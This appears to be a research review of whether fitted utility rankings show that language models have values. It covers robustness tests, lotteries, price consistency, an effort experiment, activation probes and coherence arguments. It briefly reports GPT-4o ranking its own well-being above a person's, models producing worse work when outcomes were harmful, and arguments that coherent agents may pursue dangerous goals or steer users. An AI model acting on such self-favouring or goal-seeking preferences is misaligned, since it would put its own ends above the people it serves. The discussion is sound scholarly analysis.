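Models order outcomes much better when the outcomes differ in number. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving 1 or 60 giant pandas. For a given animal, nationality or religion, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998. Numbers are easier to compare than degrees of quality. A fitted utility also pools many comparisons, so it can rise steadily with the number saved even if the model's probability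 of choosing that outcome over a particular alternative does not.

### Rewording and near-ties

Besides the translations, phrasings and option labels already described, Mazeika and colleagues varied capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, and placed the question after long software-engineering logs. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and correlated the utilities from each version of the question. The paper presents the coefficients in heatmaps and describes them in the text only as high or strong. For comparison, it includes randomly generated utilities, which are a very weak baseline because their correlations with the real ones should be near zero.

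The number of reversals that a high correlation can hide is easy to estimate. Suppose two wordings give utilities that both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. The share of pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders is then

arccos(r) / π

With r = 0.95, the second list reverses the order of about 10% of pairs, or roughly 12,600 of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes. Most reversals are between outcomes that are nearly tied. The second list reverses only 1.6% of pairs that are one standard deviation apart in the first list, but 41% of pairs that are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

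Small shifts in utility can also greatly change the exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues assume that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives. Suppose saving ten times as many lives adds one unit of utility, whatever the country. If a new wording raises one country's curve by 0.3 units, the value of its lives relative to the others doubles, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The correlation between the two full lists of utilities would hardly change.

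*Randomness, Not Representation* is less favourable about stability, concluding that surveys of models' cultural values have serious limitations. It tests three assumptions behind these surveys: that results do not depend on the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Mazeika and colleagues' rewordings always forced a choice between two options, whereas GPT-4o's apparent hierarchy of countries disappeared when a rating scale offered a neutral midpoint.

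### Lotteries

Lotteries test the fitted numbers as well as their order. Suppose $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0. If the model maximises expected utility, a lottery with an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of such lotteries from the models' choices and compared them with the averages that expected utility theory predicts. The two were closer in more capable models.

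They found a similar trend for uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average of the utilities of individual Democrats winning, weighted by how likely each win is. Across models, the error on such questions correlated at −0.68 with scores on MMLU, the exam they used to measure capability.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit to choices between guaranteed outcomes. The scale of the original utilities comes from how consistently a model chooses between pairs, and the fitting doesn't force that scale to match how the model weighs risks. But a model could come fairly close to the expected utility without averaging the utilities of the prizes. If it only ranks the lottery somewhere between $100 and $0, the error in this example is at most 1. It would be useful to compare the real errors with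 those of a simulated model that places each lottery at random between its prizes.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two final states, and checked whether the value of a starting state reflected the final states it was likely to lead to. The fit was better for more capable models. It was much worse when they assumed unrealistic links, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The fitted utilities therefore reflect some knowledge of causes, unlike a list of unrelated preferences.

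### Stated amounts of money

A model's answers about money should also agree with one another. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for flight A and $420 for flight B, and both cost $400. Flight A is worth $100 more than its price and flight B $20 more, so if the model is asked how far the price of B would have to fall for the traveller to be indifferent between them, its answer should be $80. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, 15 times each. Every prompt included a short description of what the customer wanted.

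Depending on the model, the stated price adjustment differed significantly from the one implied by the two maximum prices in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. The two methods clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 13% of the 48. Each model's answers were therefore mostly consistent about which offer was better, but often not about how much better.

Ford and colleagues also looked for the single set of dollar values that best matched all the answers. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The larger error does not show that models are worse at judging hotels, because the fit for hotels was less flexible. For each customer, it used only three values to match 23 average answers, while the fit for flights used 19 values to match 38.

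Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, found a larger contradiction in some older models. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given annual tax. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 answers about local and more distant rivers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. When asked for the highest acceptable tax for a household earning $100,000, it gave median answers of $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. GPT-4o mini had a similar gap.

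The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did much better. Their support fell steeply as the tax rose, and they valued a large region at least as highly as the local river area it contained. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued the region less than the river area in five of eight comparisons. However, Alexander and Kling asked only the four older models for a maximum tax, so it is unclear whether the amounts the newest models would state match their votes. Alexander and Kling also note that a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, could pass all their tests.

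In both studies, the models judged what would suit somebody else. A contradiction could therefore come from a poor estimate of the customer's or household's preferences rather than from incoherence in the model's own. The contradictions do show that a model can be consistent in one format and contradict itself in another. Haiku's votes never varied, so they would look perfectly decisive on their own.

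### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of measuring values on the same 5,144 situations, which ranged from everyday dilemmas to decisions about AI policy. Models rated each possible response separately, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but chose another response in all eight comparisons that included it, and wrote an answer about legal options, safety and regaining control.

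Ratings predicted choices, though imperfectly. The median model configuration, among the 17 with usable data, chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with equal ratings counted as half. The relationship was positive for all 17, and ten met all the study's criteria for a reliable effect.

The agreement was weaker for free answers. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the responses on ten broad values, such as security and achievement, and compared the resulting rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Part of the drop may come from the software that inferred values from text, which found none in nearly half of the free answers.

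*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a gap between formats. Every model appeared to care a great deal about the environment when answering standard preference questions, but much less when playing strategic games. The models also gave more weight to a partner's payoff in the questions than in the games. Their concern for equal payoffs was close to zero in both formats, so that result did carry over.

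### Acting on a preference

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models name their highest-utility option when they can answer freely. One question asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The most capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance because there were many possible answers. The result shows that the ranking extends beyond choices between "A" and "B".

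The result is weaker evidence that utilities guide action, because naming a painting is still a stated preference. A model might also name a famous painting for the same reason it picks that painting in pairwise choices, without any general tendency to seek outcomes it values. The remaining answers, up to 40%, would be easier to interpret if the paper reported how far their utilities fell below the highest.

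Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect on the quality of a model's work. They fitted utilities separately for four domains: people of different religions, animals, people of different countries, and political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the mean held-out accuracy was 0.944 and the lowest was 0.889, so these rankings were at least as consistent as those in earlier studies.

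The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompts described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told about the outcomes, compared the two entries in both orders and could declare a tie.

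The next table includes the controls. The percentages leave out ties, and a result of 50% means no difference.

| Version A | Version B | Wins for A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make a great effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
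| High-utility outcome | Help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

Changing the promised outcome from low to high utility made no reliable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A direct appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could have done better and the judges would have noticed. The appeal was compared with prompts that promised help for a children's hospital, and promising high-utility outcomes produced no better work than these prompts did.

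The lengths of the incident reports support the judges' verdicts. The appeal for effort made the reports about 66 words longer on average, while a high-utility outcome made them less than two words longer. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not change the result.

### What the null result rules out

More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes ended in a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, the high-utility side won only about 50.6% of the time, which is good evidence against a substantial average effect on writing quality. The evidence is weaker for a single model on a single task, because each such pairing had only about 138 comparisons without a tie, so an effect of several points could easily have gone undetected.

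Very large utility gaps may also have a weak effect. Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into ten groups by the difference in utility, and the high-utility side won 57.3% of about 390 comparisons in the group with the largest gaps. Chance alone would seldom produce a rate that high if the group had been chosen in advance. But the result is less surprising because it was the highest of ten, and the win rate did not rise steadily across the other groups. Across all pairs, the estimated effect of the gap was close to zero.

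The low-utility outcomes were often also good, such as saving one person, so a model might have reason to try hard in both versions. That cannot fully explain the result, because promising a high-utility outcome did not reliably improve the work compared with a competition that offered no outcome. A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists, or follow a general rule of doing its usual work whatever the reward. In either case, it could have real preferences that do not affect its effort on this kind of task.

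The models did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, so promised consequences can matter, which complicates Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that preferences do not act as incentives. The harmful outcomes involved causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and Zhou and Ackerman did not include them in the fitted rankings. If these causes ranked far below every other option, the worse work could reflect a link between very low utility and poor performance. It could equally be a milder form of the refusals that models learn in training. Comparing these causes with disliked outcomes that developers did not train against would help to separate the two explanations.

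The null result therefore counts against treating a fitted ranking as a general measure of what a model will work to achieve. It does not show that the ranking is meaningless or has no influence on which actions a model chooses. A person who prefers one charity to another might donate only to the first, yet write equally good reports for both.

Some studies do find that preferences predict such choices. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, though effects on task performance were mixed or absent. But *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier research in which measured values correlated below 0.3 with choices in donation tasks. It also reports correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between the weights models gave to values and the models' ratings of corresponding actions.

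These results may differ partly because a broad value such as generosity leaves open which charity to support, while a preference between two charities predicts that choice directly. Even a successful prediction might show only that a model answers similar questions in similar ways. A more demanding test would give a model working as an agent two equally good ways to finish a task, each with a side effect that is an outcome in the model's fitted ranking. The test would record which way the model chose, without asking it to compare the two.

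## Whether a consistent ranking amounts to having values

A language model might rank things the same way in every wording and presentation order without valuing them. A utility function exists for any complete and transitive ordering of a finite list, whatever question produced the ordering. For example, a model that always names the larger of two US cities has a utility function over cities, with New York at the top. Its answers show that it knows something about populations, but not that it wants cities to be large.

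In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) starts from representation theorems, which prove that choices meet certain conditions exactly when some objective, such as a utility function, could have produced them. One of these theorems, by Sydney Afriat, concerns a shopper who divides a budget among goods as prices change. If she buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, and later buys y when x would have cost less, her choices contradict each other. If her choices contain no such contradictions, even through longer chains of baskets, some utility function fits them all, so no further test of the same choices could show that she is irrational.

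But the theorem puts no limit on what she might be maximising. Andrews proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models, but warns that a model could pass all of them with a terrible objective. He cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answered questions that included some about food, which it presumably did not want. It averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of consistency based on Afriat's theorem, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

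Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they would prefer, but the answers may not be reports of preference. A model could answer "Which would you prefer?" by working out which outcome people generally consider better, or which answer suits a helpful assistant.

### Whose ranking it is

One model can produce different rankings depending on whom it is told to be. Mazeika and colleagues began some prompts with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted a separate set of utilities for each politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. If the utilities follow a bell curve, the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would disagree about roughly 6% of pairs, and the simulated Sanders and Trump about 46%, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings. It is more plausible that the model has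 learned what each politician would choose than that it holds both Sanders's values and Trump's.

The ranking that appears without such a sentence may also belong to a character, the Assistant that Marks and colleagues describe. An actor who plays both Sanders and Trump has political views of his own, which we can discover by talking to him off stage, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of being off stage. It may be better to attribute the values to the Assistant, the character that users normally deal with. In line with this, Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, because it is not clear that answers from different roles should agree.

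Mazeika and colleagues also showed that developers can replace a model's default ranking. They had Llama 3.3 70B play citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, six for each question, and trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to match the citizens' votes. On new questions, the smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time after training, compared with 36.6% before. The new ranking seems to have carried over at least partly to another format, which is some evidence that the training changed more than a habit of answering "A" or "B". However, the smaller model copied this ranking from another model's imitation of six people at a time, so a ranking can influence a model's open-ended answers even if it was copied.

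A model could also get a consistent ranking from common opinion. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that more capable models have more similar utilities because their training text overlaps. Common opinion has structure too, so it could produce utilities that, as they argue, are much more structured than simple biases. Most people would rank a cure for cancer above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid strike, and a model that had learned this ranking would score well on tests of coherence.

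The exchange rates fit this explanation less well. GPT-4o appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, an uncommon opinion, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's. If such results held up across formats, they would suggest that the ranking does more than repeat what people say is desirable. But they depend on close comparisons, where the evidence for a stable ranking is weakest.

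Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which one of their current preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rank these futures lower when the current preference was stronger. Both values and common opinion would predict this pattern. People who value something often do not want to stop valuing it. But the strongest preferences are usually for something good over something terrible, and almost anyone would dislike a future in which an AI preferred an asteroid strike to a cure for cancer.

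### The case for calling it a value

None of these doubts matters much if having a value just means being disposed to choose in certain ways. On this dispositional view, people who value honesty are those who tend to tell the truth, recommend honesty to others and stay honest even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Interpretationists, who draw on the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Neither view requires a further fact about whether the agent "really" has the value.

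We normally infer people's values from their behaviour. We can conclude that a neighbour cares about her garden without examining her brain, and we count her values as her own even if they came from her parents, her newspaper or her job. If a language model's ranking predicts its choices in several languages, its choices among lotteries and its answers to open questions, a critic who denies that the ranking amounts to a set of values needs to explain why models should meet a higher standard.

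The city example does not refute interpretationism, because the best explanation of those answers is a belief about populations and a tendency to answer the question correctly. If the model were asked which city it would rather live in, its answers would probably change. The same reasoning could apply to GPT-4o's answers about outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. GPT-4o may want poverty to fall, or it may have accurate beliefs about which outcomes people find acceptable and a tendency to give acceptable answers. To choose between these explanations, an interpretationist has to look at more than the answers. The finding that promised outcomes did not reliably affect the quality of models' work is slight evidence for the second.

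Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour cannot settle what it prefers if we do not know how rational it is. An agent that always takes the kayak over the horse might want the kayak and choose well, or want the horse and choose badly every time. Favouring the simpler explanation does not help, because "always choose the best" and "always choose the worst" are about equally simple. With people, we rule out the second explanation by assuming they mostly act sensibly on what they want. For a language model, we would also need an assumption about what it is trying to do when it answers a question.

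### Utility as a summary and as a mental state

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a utility function describes. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a discussion of José Luis Bermúdez's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, outlines the behaviourist reading, in which choice reveals preference, with no gap between the two, and utility merely measures preference. On this reading, saying that GPT-4o gives the kayak a higher utility than the horse just means that it usually chooses the kayak. On the mentalist reading, the utility refers to a real state of the agent that helps to cause the choice.

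Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist reading for economics as a science. They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists cannot observe directly but treat as real because their best theories refer to them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that which reading to use depends on the purpose. He prefers the mentalist reading for describing how agents behave, but thinks a theory of how agents ought to choose needs the behaviourist one.

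If a utility function fits a language model's choices well, that establishes the behaviourist claim almost by definition. Mazeika and colleagues go further and describe the utilities as a value system that guides the models' actions, which they contrast with the idea that models parrot biases from their training data. Saying that the utilities guide actions is a mentalist claim, so it has to be weighed against other accounts of what causes the answers.

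The distinction affects what we should expect a model to do in new situations. If a single inner state causes GPT-4o to choose a fall in poverty in a questionnaire, that state might also influence how it plans a company's budget. If the utilities only summarise its answers, we have much less reason to expect this.

Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even people who want psychological explanations should treat the preferences in decision theory as patterns of choice, and then infer more basic attitudes from those patterns. Under this more cautious approach, a language model's fitted ranking would be data to explain. The explanation might be a set of values, a model of public opinion, or different things for different parts of the ranking.

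The two readings may be closer than they look. Many mentalists are functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays in producing behaviour. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, saying that a model has an inner utility amounts to predicting a wider range of its behaviour, and researchers can test those predictions without first settling what a mental state is.

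### What an activation probe shows

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. As a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the activations for outcome x, the probe's estimate of its utility is

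μ(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b

Suppose there were only three activations, 0.2, 0.8 and −0.4 for the kayak and 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1 for the horse. With weights of 1, 0.5 and −1 and b = 0, the probe would give the kayak a utility of 1.0 and the horse 0.4. Real probes use thousands of activations. Mazeika and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained their probes to predict a mean and a variance for each outcome, so that the Thurstone formula would reproduce the model's choices.

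The probes predicted choices better in larger models and in later layers, and in the largest models they were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fitted utilities. They used activations from one outcome at a time, with no alternative shown. If the result is sound, those activations contain information about an outcome's place in the ranking before the model makes any comparison. This is evidence against the idea that the ranking is only a by-product of how the questions pair and order the options.

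How much the probes' accuracy counts as evidence depends on how the probes were tested. There were 500 outcomes, and a probe with thousands of weights can usually match any 500 numbers exactly, even random ones. If the outcomes in the test pairs also appeared in the training pairs, a probe could have memorised a utility for each outcome and done about as well as the ordinary fitted utilities. Larger models also tend to have more activations per layer, which makes memorising easier. Accuracy on outcomes that were absent from the training pairs would be much better evidence.

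Even a probe that passed this stricter test would show only that the activations contain the information. A probe trained on comparisons of city populations, of how often newspapers mention outcomes, or of how pleasant most people would find them should also succeed if the model represents that information in a suitable form. A probe for pleasantness might predict the preference data well, because pleasant outcomes tend to rank high. To show that the model uses the information when it chooses, researchers would have to change the activations along the direction defined by the probe's weights and see whether the choices change.

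That would be evidence of a cause, but the cause might still be the model's estimate of what people want. Failing to find a simple direction would not rule out values either. In *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics*, Dietrich and List hold that preferences are real but reject the view that behaviour should be explained in terms of brain processes. By the same reasoning, a model could have a preference that does not correspond to any single set of weights.

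### Coherence and goals

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that coherent utilities could lead to goal-directed behaviour. AI safety researchers have debated a similar inference since well before language models could be tested for coherent utilities. Some argued that agents that do not maximise expected utility will accept losing trades. They argued that highly intelligent agents will avoid such trades and will therefore pursue goals, possibly dangerous ones.

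Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If the action an agent would take in each situation is given a utility of 1 and every other action 0, the agent maximises utility perfectly. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, or an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", though neither seems to have a goal. However, Shah expects that agents that contain an explicit utility function and maximise it would usually be goal-directed.

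Shah's construction assigns utility to actions and their full history, so a model that always answers "A" gets a utility function that values answering "A". Mazeika and colleagues instead fitted utilities to a fixed list of outcomes, and cyclic preferences over that list would have fitted badly. The good fit to GPT-4o's choices is therefore evidence against such cycles. It does not show that GPT-4o has goals, because the model only answered questions in the study, and an agent can rank states of the world without acting to bring any of them about.

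*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Shah finds no logical requirement for goals, but Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sees a pressure towards them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but considers agents likely to become more coherent, other things being equal.

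Training could supply such a pressure. If developers reward a model for finishing long tasks, it will get less reward when it goes round in circles, so training will favour versions that consistently steer towards the result. This is a good reason to expect models that work as agents to have goals, but a weaker reason to expect a ranking of kayaks, carbon taxes and jobs at McDonald's to describe those goals, since the training rewards finished software and solved problems.

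### Values without a complete ranking

Having values also does not require a complete ranking. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid losing trades. The theorems cited either do not mention such trades, concern only beliefs, or assume complete preferences.

The best remaining argument for completeness is a money pump. Someone who cannot compare a car with either $3,000 or $3,100 might swap $3,100 for the car and then the car for $3,000, ending up $100 worse off. Thornley answers that such a person can avoid the loss with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up $3,100 for the car, she would keep it. This never requires her to act against a preference, because she does not prefer $3,000 to the car. But the policy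 depends on her remembering earlier choices, so studies that put each question to a language model in a separate call could not detect it.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that sometimes a person's values do not determine which option she prefers. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. She may care deeply about both freedom and security and have no preference between the two lives. If a researcher made her choose many times, her answers might vary or contradict one another, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she had no values.

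Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, weighs the standards against one another as far as possible, and then decides. An agent that applies each standard consistently could still make overall choices that look incoherent, if it weighs the standards differently from one occasion to the next.

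In the same paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that incomplete preferences could be desirable in AI systems. They imagine a system that ranks outcomes fully within each task but has no preference between tasks. It would work hard at whatever its user asked without trying to steer the user towards easier requests. A system with one utility function covering every task would have a reason to steer the user in this way. An assistant of the first kind might have firm rankings of repairs to a program and of ways to teach a class, but no settled answer when a researcher asked it to choose between a repair and a lesson. Testing it on a list that mixes many kinds of outcome would make it look less coherent than it is within each task.
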